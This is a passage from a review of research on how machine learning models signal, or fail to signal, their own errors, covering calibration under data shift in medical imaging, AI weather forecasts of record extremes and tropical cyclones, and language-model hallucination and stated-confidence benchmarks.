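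But the bias could be estimated from the training data. Kermode plotted the errors on the defect examples against a measure of the atoms' temperature and extended the trend to zero temperature to estimate the error for atoms at rest. Adding this estimate to the uncertainty brought coverage close to the target. Kermode devised the correction after seeing which properties the intervals had missed, so it still needs a test on another material. It also depended on knowing that temperature was the relevant difference, which no uncertainty method had revealed.

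### The cost of knowing the truth

Jiménez and colleagues chose a curve with a single input and with waves that their networks were likely to miss. This experiment shows that an ensemble's noise estimate can include bias, but not how often this happens in a hospital or a bank. The taxi data are more realistic, but their true noise is unknown, so the researchers used the variance outputs of five networks trained on all 1.2 million trips as a substitute. By the paper's own formula, those outputs include any bias that the five networks have. The deep ensemble's average noise estimate differed from this substitute by only 0.0004 out of 0.12, which could mean that the estimate included little bias or that the substitute included the same bias.

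The "truth" for tungsten and silicon comes from DFT, which is an approximation. Simmons and colleagues note that researchers must choose among many versions of one of its terms, each of which gives different forces for the same atoms. Bounds that contain every DFT value can therefore still miss the behaviour of the real metal. The data are also unusual in having no noise. POPS forces the model through every training value, so with noisy outcomes such as patients' recovery times, the box would widen to fit the noise.

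Most users could not repeat these checks on their own models. Building a reference distribution requires hundreds of trained networks and either a formula for the data or enough cases to split into many separate sets. A materials scientist can run DFT on a doubtful structure the same day, but a bank that rejects a loan application never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

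## Experiments that test a trained model on changed data

A researcher can test a model without knowing the true process behind its data, using only cases that have known outcomes and differ from the training data, such as blurred photographs, scans from another hospital or storms stronger than any in the training set. Such a distribution shift usually lowers accuracy. An equal fall in the model's confidence would warn users, but if confidence stays high, the extra errors are silent.

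### Early results, 2017 to 2021

Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the image networks of the time were overconfident even without any shift. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, one 110-layer network had an expected calibration error of about 17%. Their remedy, temperature scaling, adds a single number T to the softmax:

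p_k = exp(z_k / T) / (sum over all classes j of exp(z_j / T))

Here z_k is the raw score of class k and p_k is its probability. T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax, and a larger T pulls the probabilities closer together. For raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, the top probability is 93.6% at T = 1 and 73.6% at T = 2. The developer picks the T that gives the highest probability to the correct answers in a held-out set. Dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change their order, so the network gives the same answers as before. For the network above, dividing the scores by T reduced the calibration error to about 1%.

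The temperature T chosen on a held-out set suits only data like that set. Suppose accuracy and average confidence are both 90% there. If blurring the images lowers accuracy to 60% but average confidence only to 80%, the model with the same T is overconfident by 20 points. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* As they corrupted images more strongly, calibration got worse for every method they tried. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images but fell behind other methods on corrupted ones, where deep ensembles usually did best.

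D'Amour and colleagues (2020) found a related problem they named underspecification. They trained networks that differed only in their random seed. The networks were about equally accurate on the usual test images, but their accuracy differed much more on corrupted images and, for networks that grade diabetic eye disease, on images from a camera type absent from the training data. This can happen if, say, every melanoma photograph in a training set includes a ruler. A network that recognises rulers then does as well on the usual test as one that recognises melanomas, and the difference shows only on photographs without rulers. An ensemble's members will disagree on those photographs, and so reveal the problem, only if some recognise rulers and others recognise melanomas.

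### Newer vision models

In 2021 Minderer and colleagues found that the most recent architectures, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration worsened less than that of older networks when the data shifted. Newer networks are therefore not necessarily more overconfident because they are larger.

The evidence on ensembles is more mixed than it looked in 2019. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), which tests calibration on natural shifts such as a change of scanner or patient population, reviews earlier work with conflicting results. Kumar and colleagues found that ensembles of diverse, calibrated models were more robust and better calibrated, while Rahaman and Thiery showed that a deep ensemble can be no better calibrated than its members. Averaging lowers confidence where the members disagree.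 This improves calibration if the members are overconfident, but it can make an ensemble of calibrated members underconfident.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) identifies an error that softmax confidence is poorly suited to detect. Before its final layer, a network turns each image into a long list of numbers called features, and the confidence score is one number computed from them. Many changes to the features barely affect that score. If confidence depended only on the first of two features, an image with a normal first feature and a very unusual second one would get normal confidence. Their method, CANARY, checks whether the part of the features that has little effect on confidence is typical of the predicted class.

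Across five networks, CANARY matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of 385 comparisons on shifted images. It improved most on naturally unusual photographs, and its gains were larger where softmax confidence had performed poorly. These results are promising, but some of the 382 were ties, and several earlier scores did well in their inventors' tests but badly in later independent ones.

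### Nine confidence scores on medical images

In one of those independent tests, Bungert and colleagues trained classifiers on four tasks: telling benign from malignant skin lesions, finding diseases in chest X-rays, classifying microscope images of cells, and telling benign from malignant lung nodules in CT scans. They tested the classifiers on three kinds of shift. For corruption shifts, they blurred or distorted the images, changed their brightness or added noise. For acquisition shifts, they withheld all the images from certain clinics, datasets or laboratory batches during training. For manifestation shifts, they withheld certain forms of a disease, such as nodules with a spiky surface.

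The study compared nine confidence scores. Two were the largest softmax output and the softmax entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes. Three came from Monte Carlo dropout. The other four required special training, for example a second network that predicts the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class (ConfidNet), or an extra output that estimates the network's confidence (a 2018 method by DeVries and Taylor).

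The measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate on the remaining cases, averaged over all steps as the least confident cases are removed. Lower values are better. The table shows AURC in percent for four of the nine scores, averaged over three training runs.

| Test images | Softmax | Softmax averaged over dropout | ConfidNet | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
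| Skin, no shift | 0.544 | 0.544 | 0.581 | 0.801 |
| Skin, corrupted | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.979 | 1.08 |
| Skin, new clinics | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.806 | 0.882 |
| Skin, unfamiliar lesion types | 49.3 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 45.5 |
| Chest X-ray, no shift | 15.3 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 14.7 |
| Chest X-ray, new sources | 23.1 | 22.1 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Cells, no shift | 13.3 | 12.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 |
| Cells, corrupted | 55.6 | 56.5 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
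| Cells, new batches | 32.4 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 51.4 |
| Lung nodules, no shift | 6.69 | 5.80 | 5.77 | 4.99 |
| Lung nodules, unfamiliar types | 12.1 | 11.5 | 15.7 | 20.2 |

The jump from 0.5 to 49 for skin lesions came from withholding two lesion types, one benign (keratosis-like) and one malignant (actinic keratosis). Some of the unfamiliar benign lesions had the rough skin and irregular shapes that the classifier associated with cancer.

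An AURC of 49.3% is compatible with very different error rates. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the error rate would also be 49.3%, about as bad as guessing between two classes. If every wrong answer had lower confidence than every correct one, the error rate would be about 81%. If every wrong answer had higher confidence than every correct one, it would be about 18%. Accepting only confident answers would work only in the 81% case, and the system could then handle about a fifth of the images.

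No score beat plain softmax confidence across all the shifts. The DeVries and Taylor score, for example, was the best of the nine on unfamiliar skin lesions but among the worst on skin lesions without a shift. Softmax averaged over dropout did best overall. It beat plain softmax in 8 of the 13 combinations of task and shift, tied in 4 and lost in 1, but never gained more than about one percentage point. All 4 ties were on skin lesions, where plain softmax and the three dropout scores had identical results to three digits. Dropout apparently made no difference there, so the skin lesion results are weak evidence about whether it helps.

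Two related benchmarks reached similar results. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets without distribution shift, and no advanced score consistently beat softmax confidence. Jaeger and colleagues, who tested mostly non-medical images, also found softmax confidence best overall.

Some results reversed between test sets, which the averages don't show. The DeVries and Taylor score was the best when the withheld skin images came from a hospital in New York, but it fell behind when they came from one in Barcelona. Dropout made every confidence score worse on darkened chest X-rays and better on brightened ones. A hospital therefore has little reason to expect that a score that did well at one new site will do well at the next.

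### Moving a model to a new hospital

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (November 2026) reported a larger test on data from real hospitals in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks, one convolutional and one a vision transformer, on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. The networks predicted which of 12 findings each X-ray showed, such as fluid in the lungs (edema) or an enlarged heart.

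The networks still ranked the patients well. For the findings labeled at both the NIH and Stanford, the convolutional network's average AUROC fell from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. For the findings labeled at both the NIH and Hanoi, it rose from 0.829 at the NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi, probably because several radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

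The thresholds transferred much worse. At the NIH, the convolutional network detected 42% of edema cases. At Stanford, with the same threshold, it detected 0.8% (1 of 121), and the transformer detected none. The convolutional network's detection rate for enlarged hearts fell from 41% to 14%. For both conditions, it still usually gave patients with the condition higher scores than patients without it (AUROC above 0.82), but nearly all the scores were now below the threshold. A new threshold could recover many of the missed cases, but choosing one requires X-rays with known diagnoses from the new hospital, and without them the system would keep classifying almost every patient as free of edema.

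Confidence was only a weak guide to whether a network's reported findings were right. Chapagai and colleagues measured confidence as the distance between the network's raw score and its threshold. This distance separated right reports from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.69, depending on the network and the site. In Hanoi, 57% of the convolutional network's reported findings were wrong, and keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42%.

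The study's main purpose was to test saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced an answer. Developers often show them to doctors in the hope that a map highlighting the wrong place will reveal an error. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this number to a confidence-based error detector. This never improved the detector's AUROC by more than 0.011. In Hanoi it made the convolutional network's detector worse, because the detector had learned from NIH data that maps concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors, while in Hanoi they went with fewer.

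Pooling cases from several hospitals can also make an error detector look better than it is. Suppose hospitals A and B each have 100 cases, with 5 errors at A and 50 at B. A detector that gives every case at B the same high risk score and every case at A the same low one has an AUROC of 0.78 across all 200 cases. Within either hospital its AUROC is 0.5, so it can't help staff there decide which patients' scans to check. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) found this problem in tests of models that outline organs on MRI scans, and recommends evaluating each site separately.

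### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

A hospital's data can differ from the training data in many ways at once. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately made one change, removing strong tropical cyclones from a weather model's training data, and then tested the model on some of the strongest storms of recent years. These storms served as artificial gray swans, which are events that are physically possible but so rare that the historical record has no example of them.

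The model was FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead and then uses its own prediction as the next input. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Sun and colleagues prepared five versions of the data for 1979 to 2015:

- the full data
- the data without any moment at which air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removes roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above and 25% of the data
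- the data without a random 25%, but with all the strong cyclones kept
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic

They trained five networks with different random seeds on each version, 25 in all. The test set was 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached roughly Category 5, with pressure below 970 hPa (lower pressure means a stronger storm). For each storm and each version, they ran each of the five networks from 51 slightly different starting conditions, which gave 255 forecasts.

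The networks trained on the full data forecast the storms' strengthening fairly well, although the predicted storms were somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong cyclones failed to forecast it. When a forecast began before the storm had become strong, the predicted strengthening slowed sharply near 988 hPa, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. If the storm was already strong at the start, these networks predicted that it would weaken. Having less data did not cause the failure, because networks trained without a random quarter of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it.

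In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 kilometres per hour within a day. Nearly all the forecasts from the networks trained on the full data reached Category 5 pressure, but about a day late. All 255 forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980 hPa for the whole five days. Sun and colleagues point out that the forecasts gave no sign that they were wrong.

The 255 forecasts combined two common ways of estimating uncertainty, varying the seed and varying the starting conditions, and neither revealed the error. Sun and colleagues shrank the differences between starting conditions to a tenth of their usual size, which may have narrowed the range of the forecasts. But the full-data networks started from the same conditions and did predict the storms, so the smaller differences can't be the main reason for the failure.

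The usual tests would not have revealed the failure either, because the networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker storms and the paths of the strongest storms.

Tropical cyclones from other regions helped the networks predict strong ones in the western Pacific. Networks trained without strong western Pacific cyclones still predicted that such storms would strengthen, often to well below 970 hPa, and matched the full-data networks on 3 of the 13 storms. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though they reach equally low pressures and remained in the training data. Those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get it from condensing water vapour. Examples seem to help only if they involve the same physics as the new event.

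### Did AI forecasts warn of record-breaking weather?

FourCastNet is an early model, and retraining newer ones without certain events takes a lot of compute. Researchers can instead test existing models on weather that broke local records after their training data ended.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on record heat, cold and wind. It compared them with the main single forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which comes from a physics-based model. The data for 2020 alone contained 162,751 heat records, counted separately for each small area and time. The AI models were mostly better on ordinary days, but the physics-based forecast was better on all three kinds of record at nearly all lead times. The AI models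 underestimated temperatures during record heat, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

Two papers from October 2026 dispute this conclusion. These AI models predict a single number that approximates the average of the possible outcomes, because training minimises their squared error. Even a perfect average is too low on the days that turn out extreme. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. A perfect model predicts 38 °C. On the 16% of such days that break the record, its prediction is 3.1 °C too low on average. On those that break it by at least 2 °C, the prediction is 4.7 °C too low on average. The error grows with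 the margin by which the record is broken, even though the model has no cap on its predictions.

A single-number forecast can fail silently, because a user who reads "38 °C" can't tell that there is a 16% chance of a record. A probabilistic model estimates that chance by producing an ensemble, a set of different possible forecasts.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the heat of 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of record temperatures were higher than every member of the physics-based ensemble predicted. The share was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than any member of the physics-based ensemble had predicted 36 and 12 hours ahead,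 while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

The AI ensembles' probabilities were also close to the observed frequencies. In forecasts made three days ahead, records occurred 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted and 1.48 times as often as the physics-based ensemble predicted. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to between 9% and 16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often.

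So the AI ensembles gave warning of most records but missed many. When Wessel and colleagues used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, 50% to 52% of records exceeded the forecasts of every AI member, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of these misses probably occurred because a forecast for an area about 25 kilometres across cannot reproduce every local peak. A miss also doesn't always mean there was no warning, because some members may have predicted a smaller record.

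In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, on the same year. All four had better overall scores than the physics-based ensemble for heat and cold records two days ahead, but results for wind were mixed. The score counts both false alarms and misses, and about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records came from cases in which no record occurred. On the heat records that did occur, its forecasts were 3% worse than the physics-based ones. Fewer false alarms are valuable because people stop listening to a system that raises too many, but a system can raise fewer without warning people of more actual records.

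There is little evidence about the most extreme heat. Van Velthoven and colleagues found only 28 cases in which the temperature exceeded the local record for that month by more than two standard deviations of the month's highest temperature from year to year. The physics-based ensemble predicted such cases 8.3 times as often as they occurred. WeatherNext 2 predicted them about 0.7 times as often as they occurred, so its probabilities were too low.

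*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. In 2025, WeatherNext 2 predicted the storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms where the two could be compared. But it underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, and its ensemble had calibration errors.

Models may predict weak winds partly because of their data. In *TCBench*, Gomez, McGraw and colleagues (2026) attribute poor intensity forecasts by both AI and physics-based global models to coarse resolution, and found that correcting the output afterwards can help a lot. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents a model that was also trained on a database of historical cyclones. Although its inputs were coarse, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were as accurate as those from leading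 operational models at lead times at least a day shorter.

That model can produce ensembles of up to 1,000 members. If an outcome has a 1 in 200 chance, an ensemble of 50 has a 78% chance of missing it, and an ensemble of 1,000 has a 0.7% chance. More members help only if the model can produce the outcome. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, none of the forecasts from networks trained without strong cyclones reached the lowest pressures observed.

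It is still unclear whether newer models can extrapolate beyond all their training data. The good results on heat records don't settle this, because a record in one place may resemble ordinary weather elsewhere, and FourCastNet could also learn from storms in another ocean. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Its rainfall generator was trained without the most extreme storms but still produced many in the excluded range. However, the generator only has to produce plausible storms, while a forecasting model has to predict whether a particular storm will become extreme.

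### Cause and realism

Sun and colleagues can explain why their networks failed because the networks they compared differed only in their training data, and the random removal ruled out the amount of data as the cause. The winds and pressures in the forecasts did not obey a basic physical balance, but the networks trained on all the data were no better in this respect, so the missing balance doesn't explain why only some of the networks failed.

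Corrupting an image also changes only one property of it. When Bungert and colleagues brightened a photograph of a malignant lesion, the classifier's prediction changed to "benign", so the brightening must have caused the change.

Testing a model on data from a new hospital is more realistic but harder to interpret. The chest X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi differ in the patients' ages, in how common each disease is and in how people made the labels. They also differ in the direction of the beam, which passed through the patient from front to back in 38% of the NIH images, 84% of the Stanford images with a recorded direction and none of the Hanoi images. The edema threshold failed at Stanford, but the test doesn't show which of these differences was responsible, so we can't use it to predict what will happen at a fourth hospital.

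Artificial corruptions are also a poor guide to how bad real shifts will be. In Bungert and colleagues' results for plain softmax, corrupting skin images raised the AURC from 0.5 to 0.9, while unfamiliar lesion types raised it to 49. For cell images, corruption was worse, with an AURC of 56 compared with 32 for new laboratory batches. A test on blurred and noisy images may therefore miss a model's failure on a new form of the disease, or make a model look worse than it will be in practice.

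A shift in the data does not always cause errors. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) found that models still outlined organs and tumours well in some shifted scans and failed on some ordinary ones. An alarm that detects unusual inputs would send those shifted scans to a doctor unnecessarily and miss the failures on ordinary scans. Jaeger and colleagues criticise research on unusual inputs because many papers promise to detect a classifier's errors but test only whether a method can identify which dataset an image came from.

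The data used as the truth can also be wrong. Wessel and colleagues counted heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and in ECMWF's analysis, two respected reconstructions of the weather. ERA5 had 622,799 records and the ECMWF analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. An AI model trained on the ECMWF analysis often predicted records that appear only there. These predictions count as successes when the model is compared with the ECMWF analysis and as false alarms when it is compared with ERA5.

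## Tests of how well language models judge their own answers

A language model such as ChatGPT writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. It can show doubt in ways that an image classifier can't, by writing "I don't know", stating its confidence as a percentage, or answering differently when asked again. Researchers call a plausible false answer a hallucination, and it is a silent failure if it comes with none of these signs of doubt.

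### Why confident falsehoods arise

Developers train language models in two stages. Pretraining fits a base model to a huge collection of text by maximum likelihood, and post-training turns it into an assistant using example answers and rewards for good responses. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining leads to false statements even if the text contains none, and that post-training does not remove them because the usual tests favour guessing.

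Their proof relates writing to a yes-or-no test. The test mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of random false ones. A statement passes as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The bound is

share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cutoff and their share of the training text.

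The test can misclassify statements in two ways. First, a false statement may have a probability above the cutoff of 1/|E|. If a tenth of all false statements do, the model writes one of them at least a tenth of the time. Second, a true statement may fall below the cutoff. If such statements make up a tenth of the training text, the model also gives statements below the cutoff about a tenth of its total probability, give or take δ. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest goes to false ones. Adding the two cases gives the bound, which has a factor of 2 because each kind of statement makes up half of the test.

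Suppose, for example, that a model has learned the birthdays of 60% of the people in a set of questions and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for the other 40%. Each of those dates gets 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the test rejects these people's true birthdays along with the false ones. True birthdays make up half of the test, so the test's error rate is 40%/2 = 20%. If "I don't know" also counts as valid, each question has 2 valid answers and 364 false ones. With δ = 0, the model must get at least 2 × 20% − 2/364 = 39.5% of the birthdays wrong. It gets 40% × 364/365 = 39.9% wrong, so the bound is nearly exact here.

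The model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" for the 40%. But if the training text always gives a date, this answer makes δ equal to 40%, and the bound falls below zero. Pretraining penalizes such a model with an infinite loss, because the model gives the dates in the text a probability of zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A database that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise returns "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is a very poor model of ordinary text.

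Facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, raise the lower bound on a model's error rate because the model can only memorise them. Alan Turing found that the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The guaranteed error rate is only about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million.

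Misspecification also raises the bound. A model that predicts each word from the previous two cannot choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of", because the word "She" is too far back. It must be wrong at least half the time on an equal mix of such sentences about men and women. Counting letters is a modern example. When asked in ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". It receives the word as the chunks D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

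Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.1, while abstaining scores 0. They propose announcing a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so an answer with a 90% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, and answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

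One objection is that developers need not keep their models as well calibrated as the bound assumes. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained simple models on facts about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%, which fits the theory. They then made the models deliberately overconfident by repeating some training examples, in some cases as few as 5% of them. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The result is compatible with the bound because the method increases δ, but it shows that hallucination can be reduced even in the first stage of training.

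Missing facts also can't explain every hallucination. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examines nine Qwen and Llama models at the token where they settle on an answer. In 16% to 47% of hallucinated answers, depending on the model, the correct answer had a probability of at least 20% at that token, so the model had learned something about the fact it got wrong.

### How often models answer when they should abstain

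*AA-Omniscience* is a benchmark that penalises guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software, with the help of an automated question generator. Models answer from memory, without a search engine, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. A wrong answer is therefore close to a silent failure. The benchmark's hallucination rate is

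wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The rate's denominator leaves out right answers, so the share of all questions that a model gets wrong is the rate multiplied by (100% − accuracy). The benchmark also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the benchmark, removed questions that had become too easy and published new results in October 2026 as *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The table combines these with results from the original paper. For each model, the firm published two of three quantities (accuracy, rate and net score), and the third can be calculated from them.

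| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 49% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 2026 | 68% | 69% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 2026 | 59% | 11% | 5% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in October 2026, but it gave nearly five times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon because it attempted more of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. It gave a wrong answer to roughly two thirds of those questions, while Gemini 4 Carbon did so for about a ninth of its own.

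The rate alone can mislead in the other direction. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 have very different rates but got the same share of all questions wrong, though the comparison is rough because the two question sets differ somewhat. A model can also get a low rate by hardly ever answering. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard before the October revision, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in October, 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

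The net score subtracts one point for each error. In Kalai and colleagues' proposed scheme, this corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, which is low for a lawyer or a doctor. With no penalty for errors, Fable 5.1 is a better choice than Gemini 4 Carbon, with 68 points against 59. Gemini 4 Carbon overtakes it once the penalty reaches about half a point per error. With a penalty of 9 points per error, Gemini 4 Carbon scores about 18 and Fable 5.1 about −130.

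### Asking for a percentage

Abstaining is all-or-nothing, but a user who wants to set a threshold needs a number. The simplest way to get one is to ask the model. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer to each and the probability that it was right. The questions were split equally among physical scenes, calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times. A volunteer with internet access answered them once, with one minute per question.

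| | Right | Brier score | ECE | Brier score of a constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 0.145 | 0.096 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.251 | 0.169 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.344 | 0.247 |

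For comparison, the last column shows the Brier score calculated for a model with the same accuracy whose confidence in every answer equals that accuracy. This confidence contains no information about which answers are wrong.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The gap between the two is small, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same Brier score to three digits, and their calibration errors differ by about as much as Gemini's varied between runs. A clearer case is the pair with 69% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave much more useful confidence than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score was no better than a constant 69% would have earned.

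The paper also counts five of the 15 models as worse than random guessing because their Brier scores exceed 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence. This comparison is too harsh, because someone who is right 60% of the time and always states 60% would also count as worse than random guessing, with a score of 0.24. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored much worse than a constant confidence would have. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or above 80%, with little relation to whether they were right.

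Question difficulty strongly affects overconfidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. They were underconfident on easy science questions and overconfident on hard logic puzzles, a pattern that psychologists have long observed in people.

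Michael and colleagues also built a test with adjustable difficulty. They gave a model a person's sex and minimum age, and it guessed the age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual chance. For guesses within one year, the models stated 34% on average, but the actual chance was 10%. One possible reason is that stated confidence falls less than accuracy does as questions get harder. If so, a confidence threshold that works on ordinary questions will let through too many errors on hard ones.

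### Confidence in work with documents

Many models are used as agents that search through files and combine what they find. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models on 41 questions about a synthetic collection of financial documents, three times each. In one condition the models had only the documents that contained the answer, and in the other they had to find those documents among many others. They had to give an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100.

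In the easier condition, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence for all 123 of its answers. Its average confidence was 98.5%, and 83% of the answers were right. All 21 of its errors were therefore silent at a 90% threshold, and a higher threshold would probably not help much because its stated confidences were so close together. Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence for 97 answers, of which 5 were wrong. With the full collection of documents, 9 of Claude Fable 5's 81 answers at or above the threshold were wrong, compared with 22 of 118 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

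Across the six models in the harder condition, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%, and 9% had one below 50%. Both figures depend on an automatic grader that rejected some correct answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". Under corrected grading, the 72% falls to about 50%. The study can't be used to rank the models because it has only 41 questions from a single author at a company, but there were many confident errors under either grading.

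The same stated confidence can correspond to very different accuracy in different models. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. DeepSeek V4 stated 88% confidence on average and was right 23% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 stated 67% and was right 94% of the time. In five of the six models, confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Three texts are far too few to estimate how common these problems are, and Lee chose them because they run against stereotypes about age. The results still show that users can't apply one model's confidence threshold to another.

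### One hundred open problems

A model can also estimate its chance of success before it starts. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested this on research mathematics. They asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open problems in geometric analysis (the study of curved shapes using differential equations) that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and asked it to state that chance for each. The model then worked on all of them for about three weeks.

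Khaitan and colleagues excluded 8 problems that already had solutions and 5 with faulty wording. For the remaining 87, the average stated chance of success was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved 9, and the proof checker Lean verified the results.

| Stated chance | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
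| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

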